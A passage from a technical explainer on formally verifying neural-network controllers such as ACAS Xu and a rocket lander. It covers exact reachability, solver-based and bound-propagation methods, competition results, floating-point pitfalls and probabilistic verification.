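parts, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and five inputs, so it can create at most about 2.4 million regions, although 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵ conceivable patterns. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses a similar argument to show that for certain architectures, verification breaks down into a number of linear programs that grows only polynomially.

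More inputs weaken this limit. With nine inputs, the 20 neurons in the rocket controller's first layer can create up to 431,910 regions, over 40 per cent of the 1,048,576 conceivable on/off patterns.

The number of cuts also depends on the size of the input region. A small region crosses few of the boundaries, so most neurons keep the same sign throughout and cause no cuts. One ACAS Xu property covers the entire input space, and Bak and colleagues had to explore hundreds of millions of paths before they found a violation.

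Neither reason guarantees a quick result. The amount of computation also depends on the weights, and it differed between the three rocket controllers even though they have the same architecture. When Yang and colleagues used the purely exact method, the reachability analysis for one repair, which covers several successive versions of a controller, took 12 to 56 minutes and up to 49 GB of memory.

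More processors speed up the computation because the pieces don't affect one another. One of Tran and colleagues' checks took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten.

### Solvers that look for a single bad input

Another family of complete methods writes the input region, the network and the unsafe set as one system of constraints, without computing the reachable set. A solver then checks whether any input satisfies all the constraints. If none does, the network is safe.

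Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues tried on ACAS Xu, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming. Simplex adjusts a candidate solution step by step until it meets all the linear constraints. Reluplex adds steps that correct a candidate when a neuron's input and output do not match the ReLU, and it splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when these corrections do not resolve the mismatch. Marabou is a newer, faster version.

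Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron a switch δ that must be either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output z has to satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

These conditions force z = x when δ = 1 and z = 0 when δ = 0, so they reproduce the ReLU exactly. An early paper in this line of work, *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), showed how to encode each layer as linear constraints for a linear programming solver. Everett notes that mixed-integer programming solves the problem exactly but is often too slow for networks of a reasonable size. The worst case is still exponential, since n switches have 2ⁿ settings.

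The answer is also less informative. For the toy network with b = −0.5, a mixed-integer solver that minimises y returns x = 0 and y = −0.5. A solver that only looks for a violation might return x = 0.1, where y = −0.3. Both results prove the network unsafe, but neither shows that more than a third of the input interval is unsafe. With b = 0.25, the first solver reports that the lowest possible output is 0.25, and the second reports that no violation exists.

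This is enough if an engineer only needs to know whether the controller satisfies a property. A reachable set is more useful for repairing the controller or for checking several rules on the same input region, because it can be reused, as Tran and colleagues point out. Checking a stricter version of the rocket's property 1, with limits below zero, would require only a new intersection with the stored pieces, whereas a solver would have to start again. Property 2 has a different input region, so it needs its own reachable set.

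### What "exact" means on a computer

The reachable set is exact for a network that computes with real numbers, but the network on board a vehicle almost always computes with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that the two networks compute different functions and that a proof about one doesn't automatically hold for the other.

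In floating-point arithmetic, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A neuron in the rocket controller's later layers adds up 20 products, and different processors may add them in different orders. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but badly on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this.

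Those networks were designed to deceive, and an ordinary rocket controller is unlikely to contain anything similar. Its rounding errors should be tiny, but the rocket's properties depend on the signs of the outputs, so a tiny error can matter when an output is near zero. For example, if the exact value of y₂ is −10⁻¹⁷ and y₃ is positive, the on-board computer might compute y₂ as 0 and issue a command that violates property 1, even though the proof is correct.

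The verifier has its own rounding errors. According to Szász and colleagues, the solvers behind many complete methods may also use shortcuts that break soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's results, so the problem can occur in practice.

One response is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding, but current tools are not good at this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 test cases. The best configuration gave the correct answer in 375 cases, a wrong one in 69, and no verdict in the rest. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, is more promising for small controllers because its rounding error has a known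 limit.

A simpler precaution is to leave a margin. If an engineer can show that rounding never changes a raw output by more than ε, the verifier can enlarge the forbidden quadrant of property 1 to y₂ ≥ −ε and y₃ ≥ −ε. A controller that stays out of the larger quadrant in exact arithmetic will also stay out of the original one when it runs on the rocket's computer, provided the verifier's own rounding errors are accounted for. The toy network with b = 0.25 would pass such a test easily, since its lowest output is 0.25 above the limit.

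## Faster checks that bound the output from outside

Exact analysis is slow because it cuts a set in two whenever a neuron's input range crosses zero. An over-approximation avoids the cut by replacing the neuron with a convex region that contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce, so the analysis continues with a single, slightly larger set. If the final output set does not overlap the forbidden quadrant, the controller satisfies the property, but an overlap may be a false alarm.

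### Two convex regions for one neuron

Suppose a neuron's input x lies between lb and ub, with lb < 0 < ub. A plot of its output z = max(0, x) is a bent line from (lb, 0) through (0, 0) to (ub, ub). The smallest convex region around this line is the triangle with those three corners:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ ub(x − lb)/(ub − lb)

This is the tightest possible convex region for a single neuron. But every neuron whose input range crosses zero adds more of these constraints, and finding the range of a later neuron under all of them requires linear programming.

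Zonotopes avoid the linear programs. A zonotope is a centre plus or minus a list of vectors, so the highest value of any coordinate is the centre's value plus the absolute values of that coordinate in all the vectors. The lowest value is the same with a minus sign. A zonotope has to be symmetric about its centre, though, and a triangle isn't. Zonotope methods therefore use a parallelogram:

λx ≤ z ≤ λ(x − lb) for lb ≤ x ≤ ub, where λ = ub/(ub − lb)

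Its upper side is also the top of the triangle, and its lower side runs parallel to this through the origin. The same region can be written as

z = λx + μ + με, where μ = −λ·lb/2 and −1 ≤ ε ≤ 1

so a neuron that crosses zero rescales one coordinate, shifts it by μ and adds one vector of length μ to the list. The rocket controller has 100 ReLU units. They can add at most 100 vectors to the nine that describe the input box, whereas exact analysis can in principle double its number of pieces 100 times.

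The parallelogram has an area of −lb·ub, twice that of the triangle. All the extra area lies below the bent line, and part of it has z < 0, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

### A false alarm on the toy network

The toy network y = 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + b has an exact output range of [0.25, 2.25] when b = 0.25, so it never produces an unsafe output (y ≤ 0). Both hidden neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, which gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. With parallelograms, their outputs become

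z₁ = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε₁

z₂ = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂

and the output layer gives

y = 2z₁ + z₂ + 0.25 = 1 + 0.5x + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂

Since x, ε₁ and ε₂ each lie between −1 and 1, y lies within 1.25 of 1, and the computed range is [−0.25, 2.25]. That range includes unsafe outputs, so the check raises a false alarm. The lowest value comes from x = −1 and z₁ = −0.5, but the real neuron cannot output −0.5.

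The triangle prevents this because it requires z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, so y can't fall below 0.25. Splitting the input interval at x = 0 also works. Neither neuron changes sign on either half, so neither needs an approximation.

Although it is the crudest method, interval bound propagation would have proved this network safe. It tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, which here are 0 and 1 for both, and gives the range [0.25, 3.25]. The upper limit is far too high, but the lower limit is exact. For the two-thruster controller, where right thrust is max(0, x) and left thrust is max(0, −x), interval bounds cannot rule out both thrusters firing above half power at once. The parallelograms can, because they limit right thrust to 0.5x + 0.5 and left thrust to −0.5x + 0.5, which always add up to 1. A verifier can therefore gain by computing several kinds of bound and keeping the best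 of each.

The triangle can also raise false alarms. At x = 0, it allows both thrusters to run at half power, although both are actually off. It would therefore wrongly report a violation if the rule forbade running both above 40 per cent at once.

The approximation adds less area when the input region is smaller. If halving a region shrinks a neuron's range from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5], the area of its parallelogram falls from 1 to 0.25. If the range no longer crosses zero, the added area disappears. Error also accumulates through the network, because a loose range in one layer enlarges the shapes in the next, which loosens the ranges after that. Yang and colleagues give this accumulation as their reason for basing repair on exact analysis. Many neurons are likely to cross zero over the rocket's whole nine-dimensional box, so a single pass over it is unlikely to prove much.

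### Bounds made of straight lines

The most successful verifiers today use a related idea, linear bound propagation. Instead of pushing a set forward through the layers, they look for two linear functions of the network's inputs that enclose its output everywhere in the region:

Ax + p ≤ N(x) ≤ Bx + q

CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. For a ReLU network, it can work backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To find a lower bound, CROWN replaces the ReLU of each positively weighted neuron with a straight line below it, and the ReLU of each negatively weighted neuron with a line above it. The result is a linear function of the previous layer. CROWN repeats the substitution until only the inputs are left. As Everett points out, the minimum or maximum of the final function then follows in closed form. Over a box, each input takes whichever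 end of its range gives the lower or higher result.

The line above a ReLU is the top of the triangle. For the line below there is a choice, since z ≥ sx holds for any slope s between 0 and 1. In the toy network with b = 0.25, slopes s₁ and s₂ for the two neurons give

y ≥ (2s₁ − s₂)x + 0.25

and over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 the lowest value of the right-hand side is

0.25 − |2s₁ − s₂|

With both slopes at 0.5, the bound is −0.25, which gives the same false alarm as before. With both at 1, the bound is worse, at −0.75. With both at 0, it is 0.25, which proves the network safe.

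A refinement called α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps that raise the lower bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can cause a false alarm but can't make the verifier pass an unsafe network.

Tight bounds on single outputs may not be enough for the rocket. Property 1 forbids y₂ and y₃ from both being at least 0, so a verifier can prove it on a region by showing that y₂ is negative throughout, or that y₃ is. But a good controller might correct a rightward lean with the engine in some states and with the thrusters in others. Each output is then positive somewhere in the region, and even the exact range of each output would not show whether the property holds. The verifier has to divide the region into parts where one output stays negative, or consider both outputs together.

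### Branch and bound

Branch and bound automates this division. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole region. If they rule out the unsafe set, the property is proved, and if a trial input produces an unsafe output, the property is false. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each half. The proof is complete when the bounds rule out the unsafe set in every remaining part.

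Verifiers commonly split the problem either by cutting the input box in half along one input or by picking a neuron whose input range crosses zero and treating its active and inactive cases separately. Splitting a neuron removes its approximation. Once every such neuron is split, the network is linear on each part, so the verifier eventually reaches a definite answer, though in the worst case this takes as many parts as exact enumeration. β-CROWN feeds the conditions from neuron splits (for example, that a neuron's input is positive) back into the linear bounds, so that each split also tightens the bounds on the rest of the network.

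Cutting the input region into smaller boxes suits networks with few inputs. The rocket controller, with nine, is near the limit. Halving each input's range once gives 512 boxes, and halving each a second time gives 262,144. The choice of which box to cut next, and along which input, therefore matters a great deal. Everett describes one way to make fewer cuts when the aim is a tight output range. The program first runs random samples through the network and records the range of their outputs. It then stops cutting any box whose computed outputs already lie inside this range, since further cuts there couldn't tighten the overall result.

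### What the competition results show

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, compares these methods on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in both years combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors.

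A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400. The table compares seven of the tools.

| Tool | Main technique | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
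| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and branch and bound | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | logic solver combined with bounds | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | star sets, approximate and exact | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
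| SuperSimple | linear bounds without branching | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | star sets, approximate and exact | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or about 94 per cent. One benchmark had 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of 116 seconds each, although some took days when researchers first ran them.

SuperSimple gives an idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for a violation, runs CROWN and α-CROWN once each, and stops if the bounds are inconclusive. It found 1,007 violations, not far below the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties against 1,982. Part of this gap arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN has other ways to tighten its bounds. But proofs would be expected to suffer more without branching, because they have to cover the whole region, while a violation requires finding only one bad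 input.

The scores are a poorer guide to which method suits a small controller. Many of the benchmarks are image classifiers with thousands of inputs, and a tool scores no points on benchmarks it cannot run. nnenum, a tool built around star sets, was entered in only 13. The benchmarks did not include the rocket lander. The winner, α,β-CROWN, can also time out on large problems. On six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, it exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per property on 2,994 of 60,000 properties.

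The last column of the table shows that a program can give wrong answers even when the algorithm it implements is sound. Even the winner gave a wrong answer, though some of the errors in the column are missing counterexamples rather than false proofs. Wrong proofs are hard to catch because the correct answer to a difficult problem is usually unknown. The competition therefore includes SoundnessBench, a set of artificial problems, some of which contain violations that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. A verifier that reports a proof on a problem with a violation has a bug. Vibecheck, which came second, had no wrong answers even though its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

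### Bounds as a filter for exact search

Yang and colleagues need more than a proof or a single bad input, because their repair method uses all the states in which the controller breaks a rule. They therefore keep the exact search but use an over-approximation to skip the parts that don't matter:

1. Take a set that the exact search has reached, beginning with the input box.
2. Push a copy of it through all the remaining layers, with a parallelogram for every neuron that crosses zero.
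3. If the resulting output set misses the unsafe set, drop the original set and everything that would have come from it.
4. Otherwise, process the original set exactly through the next layer, which may cut it into several pieces, and go back to step 1 with each piece in turn.
5. When a piece reaches the output, intersect it with the unsafe set and trace the overlap back to the states that cause it.

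Every set dropped in step 3 is safe, so the search still finds the exact set of unsafe states. A false alarm in step 3 slows the search but doesn't affect the result. The search is depth-first, which keeps memory use down.

With b = 0.25, the toy network fails the first test because the computed range goes down to −0.25. The exact search then cuts the interval at x = 0, and both halves pass. With b = −0.5, both halves contain unsafe inputs, so the filter drops nothing and the time spent on it is wasted.

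The filter has to be fast because the search may run it on thousands of sets. It also has to start from a polytope of any shape, since that is what the exact search produces halfway through the network. Yang and colleagues use a vertex-based zonotope, which combines the polytope's vertices with a list of vectors. An ordinary zonotope would first have to enclose the polytope, which would add error before the first neuron. At each neuron whose input range crosses zero, the method rescales and shifts one coordinate of every vertex and adds one vector. The highest value of a coordinate is its highest value at any vertex plus the sum of its absolute values in the vectors. The method needs no linear program, and the number of stored vertices doesn't grow.

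On the rocket lander, Yang and colleagues report that the combined search ran 3.6 to 6.8 times faster than exact search alone, with a mean of 4.7, and used 61.7 to 70.2 per cent less memory. The lower end of the speed range seems slightly too favourable, since the time for the fifth repair of the third controller fell from 3,277.3 to 997.0 seconds, a factor of 3.3. The memory saving may matter more in practice than the speed, because a run that took 49 GB would need only about 15 to 19 GB, which an ordinary desktop can provide.

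These figures compare two versions of the same group's method on three small controllers, and they don't show how it performs against a verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The same paper's results show no similar speed-up for HorizontalCAS, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The filter saves more time than it takes only if it drops enough sets early. Dropping a set after the first layer avoids four more layers of cutting, but the saving shrinks to almost nothing for a set dropped just before the output.

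### Testing for overlap with a quadrant

Step 3 is safe only if the verifier reliably detects when a set overlaps the unsafe quadrant. A set can overlap the quadrant even when all its vertices lie outside, as the segment from (y₂, y₃) = (−1, 3) to (3, −1) does, so the verifier can't drop a set just because none of its vertices is unsafe.

A sound test checks each constraint separately. The unsafe set requires both y₂ ≥ 0 and y₃ ≥ 0. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, so if y₂ is negative at every vertex, it is negative throughout the polytope, and the polytope misses the unsafe quadrant. The same holds for y₃. The verifier may therefore drop a set when at least one constraint fails at every vertex. In the example, the second vertex satisfies y₂ ≥ 0 and the first satisfies y₃ ≥ 0, so the test correctly keeps the segment.

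This test can also keep a harmless set. The segment from (−3, 1) to (1, −3) lies well outside the quadrant, but the test keeps it because each constraint again holds at one end. Checking the sum y₂ + y₃ would show that the segment misses the quadrant, because the sum is −2 at both ends and can't be negative anywhere in the quadrant. In general, whenever a polytope misses the quadrant, some weighted sum of y₂ and y₃, with weights of zero or more, is negative at all its vertices. A linear program can find the weights, but running one for every set would lose much of the speed the filter is meant to provide. The combined search can reasonably accept some false alarms here and resolve them in the exact steps.

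Yang and colleagues' preprint can be read as describing either test. One of its formulas takes the minimum of each constraint over the vertices, which amounts to the sound version. The procedure is described as checking whether any vertex meets all the constraints, which is the shortcut if taken literally. *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, a later workshop paper by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues on their software, Veritex, describes the over-approximate analysis as sound and incomplete. This suggests that they intend the sound version, but confirming which test the program runs would require checking the code.

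Anyone who reuses the method should check this point, because the error would not show up in the performance figures. The shortcut drops every set that the sound test drops and some others, so a program using it would run at least as fast and might report fewer violations. The simplest safeguard is to run the exact search once on the final controller, without the filter. For the rocket lander this takes less than an hour, and the proof doesn't depend on the overlap test in step 3.

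## Estimating how probable a violation is

The verdict "unsafe" means only that at least one bad state exists. Two rocket controllers can both violate property 1, one in a tiny part of the nine-dimensional input box and the other in half of it. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues) points out that a verifier that returns "unsafe" for both networks does not distinguish these cases, although an engineer choosing between the networks would want to know the difference.

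### From a verdict to a probability

One remedy is to count the violations instead of looking for a single one. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) did this early on for binarized networks, a restricted class, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. When states are continuous, one measures the volume of the unsafe region instead. An exact method can repeatedly halve the state region until every part is either wholly safe or wholly unsafe, then add up the volumes of the unsafe parts. However, each part needs its own complete verification, and Marzari and colleagues note that the counting problem is #P-hard. This is the equivalent of NP-hardness for counting problems, so nobody expects to find an efficient exact method.

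Volume also treats every state as equally likely. A more useful measure weights the states by how often they occur. If the state x follows a stated probability distribution D, the quantity sought is

p = P(N(x) ∉ U), where x follows D

so p is the probability that the controller obeys the rule, and 1 − p is the probability of a violation. Verifiers usually can't compute p itself, so they enclose it between two proven bounds:

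L_s ≤ p ≤ U_s

The gap U_s − L_s is the share of the probability that the verifier has not managed to classify as safe or unsafe.

The probability of a violation can change greatly with the input distribution, even when the network and its unsafe region stay the same. For example, the toy network y = 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + b with b = −0.5 is unsafe for inputs from −0.5 to 0.25. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the probability of a violation is 37.5 per cent. If x follows a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, most inputs fall near zero and the probability rises to about 82 per cent.

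The least computationally demanding way to estimate p is to draw random states and count how many break the rule. *SAVER* (2024) presents a toolbox for verification by sampling. If n random states are all safe, one can claim with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that a random state is safe with probability at least R. For example, 10,000 safe samples support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that this probability is at least 99.97 per cent. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) observe in *BaB-prob* that sampling works for any network but needs more samples as the required confidence rises. The claim can still be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative. Proven bounds don't carry this risk, but they can be too far apart to be useful.

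### Giving a star set a probability

ProbStar, which Tran and several co-authors introduced in 2023 and implemented in their tool StarV, adds probabilities to exact reachability. A ProbStar is a star set whose weights α not only meet linear constraints Cα ≤ d but also follow a Gaussian distribution. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines its probability as

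P(Cα ≤ d), where α follows N(μ, Σ)

with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix records how widely each weight varies and how the weights vary together.

This fits the exact algorithm well, because the network's layers change only the centre, the vectors and the constraints, not the distribution of α. After the algorithm intersects a piece with the unsafe set, the piece's contribution to the violation probability is the probability that α meets all the resulting constraints. The pieces overlap only along their edges, which have probability zero, so the violation probability is the sum of these contributions.

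In the toy network with b = −0.5, the piece with x ≤ 0 is unsafe for −0.5 ≤ α ≤ 0 and the piece with x ≥ 0 is unsafe for 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.25. Under the Gaussian above, these intervals have probabilities of 0.477 and 0.341, which add up to the total of 82 per cent.

The method truncates the input Gaussian, considering only the part inside the input region. In an experiment that Tran and colleagues report on an ACAS Xu network, this part held 98.7 per cent of the probability. The remaining 1.3 per cent lay outside the region, where the analysis could not determine safety.

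Computing every piece is slow, so StarV also has an approximate mode that drops any intermediate set whose probability falls below a threshold. It then calculates the upper bound on the violation probability as if every dropped set were unsafe. For the same ACAS Xu network, the exact mode produced 376,352 output sets in 1,287 seconds and gave a violation probability of 0.0009 per cent. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the number of sets fell to 4,874 and the time to 228 seconds, but the upper bound rose to 5.4 per cent because the dropped sets, though each very improbable, together had about 6,000 times the probability of the actual violations.

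The exact figure is also uncertain. Tran and colleagues drew ten million random samples and obtained a violation probability of 0.00004 per cent, or four violations. The exact figure implies about 90, a difference far too large to be chance. The sampler and the verifier may have used different distributions, or one of the calculations may be wrong. The exact mode computes the sets exactly, but the program has to approximate the violation probability numerically, because there is no general formula for the probability that a Gaussian falls inside a polytope with many sides.

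### Sorting the input space into boxes

Li and colleagues avoid this numerical problem by using boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute. If the inputs are independent Gaussians with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the probability that input i lies between aᵢ and bᵢ is

P(aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ) = ½ · [erf((bᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 · σᵢ)) − erf((aᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 · σᵢ))]

where erf, the error function, is a standard function that gives areas under the bell curve. The probability of the whole box is the product of these values over all the inputs. If the inputs are correlated, a change of coordinates makes them independent, and the boxes become tilted in the original coordinates.

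The verifier collects boxes that it has proved entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The lower bound L_s is the total probability of the safe boxes, and the upper bound U_s is 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe ones.

Suppose there are two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the verifier has classified two boxes:

- The box with x₁ from −2 to 0 and x₂ from −2 to 2 is safe. Its probability is 0.477 × 0.954 = 0.456.
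- The box with x₁ from 1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 2 is unsafe. Its probability is 0.136 × 0.954 = 0.130.

So L_s = 0.456 and U_s = 1 − 0.130 = 0.870, which leaves a probability of 0.415 undecided. Most of this (0.326) comes from the strip between the two boxes, and the rest comes from outside the square from −2 to 2. If the verifier then splits the strip at x₁ = 0.5 and proves the left half safe, L_s rises to 0.638 and the undecided probability falls to 0.232.

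The difficulty is choosing where to cut. Halving boxes without regard to the network wastes time on regions that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so Li and colleagues use random samples to find the boundary between the two:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability. At the start there is a single box that contains nearly all of the probability.
2. Draw samples from the box, some from the input distribution and some uniformly, and run them through the network. If both safe and unsafe outputs appear, discard most of the samples whose outputs lie far from the safety boundary.
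3. Build a regression tree from the remaining samples. The tree splits the box along one input at a time and chooses cuts that make the outputs on each side as similar as possible, with a preference for cutting where the samples are widely spread. Its leaves are smaller boxes.
4. Compute bounds for each leaf with CROWN, which encloses the network's output between linear functions, and file the leaf as safe, unsafe or undecided.
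5. Return to step 1 with the new list.

The samples affect only where the program cuts. An unlucky sample can waste time on a useless cut, but it can't put an unsafe box on the safe list, because CROWN has to prove every classification. The method also works with networks that aren't piecewise linear, which ProbStar can't handle.

Li and colleagues prove that the gap eventually falls below any chosen ε if the program continues until the total probability of the undecided boxes is below ε. In their experiments, they used a weaker rule, stopping once no single undecided box had a probability above ε. With ε = 10⁻³, 650 boxes just under the limit would leave almost 65 per cent of the probability undecided.

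### How much stays undecided on the rocket

Li and colleagues tested their method and ProbStar on two rocket controllers from the ProbStar work. Both methods ignored regions with a probability below 10⁻³. The times in the table are for runs without parallel computing.

| Controller and property | Undecided, ProbStar | Undecided, Li and colleagues | Time, ProbStar | Time, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
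| Controller 0, property 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 418 s | 172 s |
| Controller 0, property 2 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 598 s | 85 s |
| Controller 1, property 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 438 s | 71 s |
| Controller 1, property 2 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 320 s | 23 s |

The newer method leaves less undecided than ProbStar in all four cases and is 2.4 to 14 times faster. With parallel computing it takes 13 to 34 seconds, but comparing parallel times is less fair because the newer method runs on a graphics processor, while ProbStar runs on ordinary processor cores. The published parallel times for ProbStar also give 225.331 seconds for two different cases, which looks like a copying error.

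In the first case, the undecided share falls by only a tenth, and the remaining interval covers almost two thirds of the range from 0 to 1. In the last case, the gap of 0.08 would be narrow enough to be useful, but the paper gives only the gap for the rocket, not L_s and U_s. The probability that the controller obeys the rule could be between 0.92 and 1, for example, or between 0.40 and 0.48.

Plain sampling would give a narrower range. Testing ten thousand random states estimates the probability to within about one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, and a network with 100 hidden units can process them almost instantly. Unlike a sample, a proof can't be wrong through bad luck, which matters most for rare violations. But a method that ignores regions below 10⁻³ may miss those violations too.

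The cut-off partly causes ProbStar's wide gaps. Without it, ProbStar would follow every piece to the output, and the only remaining uncertainty would come from numerical error and the probability outside the input region. This may be feasible for the rocket, since Yang and colleagues completed the exact reachability analysis for whole repairs in under an hour. But ProbStar would also have to compute the probability of every unsafe piece in nine dimensions, so the total time is hard to predict.

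The results on ACAS Xu look much better. Across nine networks, the method of Li and colleagues left between 0.015 and 0.076 undecided, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar. But ACAS Xu has five inputs instead of nine, and its cut-off was 10⁻⁵, a hundred times finer than for the rocket, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the number of inputs. A finer cut-off on the rocket would narrow the gap but take longer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the number of boxes still grows rapidly as inputs are added. They also found that some boxes barely touch the safety boundary but still need many cuts.

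For ACAS Xu they do publish both bounds, and the improvement comes from the lower one. The new method's lower bound is higher on all nine networks, so it proves more of the probability safe. ProbStar's upper bound is lower on eight of the networks and equal on the ninth, so it proves more of the probability unsafe. An engineer who wants a guaranteed minimum for the probability of a violation would learn more from ProbStar.

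The choice of settings and comparison methods may also have favoured the new method. Li and colleagues tuned their method on controller 1 with property 1, one of the four cases in the table, but ran ProbStar with its default parallel settings. On ACAS Xu, they compared their method with a basic branch-and-bound method that always halves a box along its longest side. This basic method exceeded the two-hour limit on every network. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, report that their more refined version cut solving times on various benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

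Another way to cope with many inputs is to split neurons instead of boxes. Wang and Tsiotras divide the problem according to whether a chosen neuron's input is negative, use linear bounds to enclose the probability of each branch, and add up the results. They prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks and report that it beats earlier methods when the number of inputs is medium to high. It requires the safe outputs to be those where a single number is positive, whereas property 1 allows y₂ < 0 or y₃ < 0. One extra ReLU fixes this, because

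ReLU(y₂ − y₃) − y₂

is positive exactly when at least one of the two outputs is negative. The method could therefore run on the rocket lander, but Wang and Tsiotras tested it on untrained networks, image classifiers and competition benchmarks, so it is unclear whether it would do better with nine inputs.

### Where the input distribution comes from

All of these bounds are proved for one stated distribution. If the rocket's states follow a different one, the bounds may be wrong even though the proof is correct. In the toy network, moving the Gaussian's mean to 0.75 and halving its standard deviation to 0.125 reduces the probability of a violation from 82 per cent to about 0.003 per cent.

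Two published results for the same ACAS Xu network and property disagree, although both use a cut-off of 10⁻⁵. Using ProbStar, Li and colleagues put the violation probability between 0.28 and 6.6 per cent, while Tran and colleagues report an exact result of 0.0009 per cent. Both can be right only if the set-ups differed, for instance in the input distribution. For the rocket, the main text of Li and colleagues' paper gives neither the means nor the standard deviations of the inputs, so readers can't tell which states the reported gaps describe.

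There is little reason to expect the rocket's state variables to follow a Gaussian distribution, although assuming one is convenient. The previous engine angle and side thrust are controller outputs, so they depend on the state one step earlier. They also have hard limits, and a controller that often steers at full strength would produce many values at those limits and few in between. Tilt and angular velocity are also linked, because a rocket that has been rotating to the right for a while will usually be leaning to the right.

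Ignoring dependence between inputs can greatly change the estimated probability of a violation. Suppose a controller fails only when two inputs are both extreme, and each is extreme 10 per cent of the time. If the inputs are independent, the controller fails 1 per cent of the time. If they are always extreme together, it fails 10 per cent of the time, and if they are never extreme together, it never fails.

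Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, warn that reducing uncertain knowledge to one precise distribution can create a false sense of confidence. Their method instead lets an engineer specify how much probability each interval of an input may hold and limit how strongly the inputs may depend on one another. The resulting bounds hold for every distribution that fits these limits. In the example above, if nothing is known about the link between the two inputs, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, work on a related approach and note that an earlier version gave overly cautious bounds. Such caution would further widen the gaps for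 the rocket, which are wide even with a single distribution.

Recorded flights can provide a more realistic distribution of states, and the simulator can produce as many as needed. But the states that occur depend on the controller, so a distribution recorded with one controller may not suit another. Because a repair changes how the controller flies, recordings should be checked to see whether they still apply before they are used to compute the probability both before and after the repair.

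Each of the rocket's properties applies only within its input region, so a violation probability of 8 per cent there does not measure how often the rocket enters the region. If 2 per cent of all decisions fall in the region, 0.16 per cent of all decisions violate the property. With 600 decisions in a descent, this averages about one violation per flight. Because successive states are similar, the violations would probably cluster, so many flights might have none and a few might have dozens.

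A model of the physics could supply the distribution, which would otherwise have to be assumed. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz et al.) combines an over-approximation of the controller with a model of the vehicle's motion, including random disturbances, to obtain safety probabilities for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The states the controller reaches then follow from its earlier actions.

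## Following controller and physics over many steps

Closed-loop analysis starts from a set of states and works out everywhere the vehicle can go from there. It repeats the same operations at every time step:

1. Take the set Xₖ of states the vehicle may be in at step k. X₀ is the set of permitted starting states.
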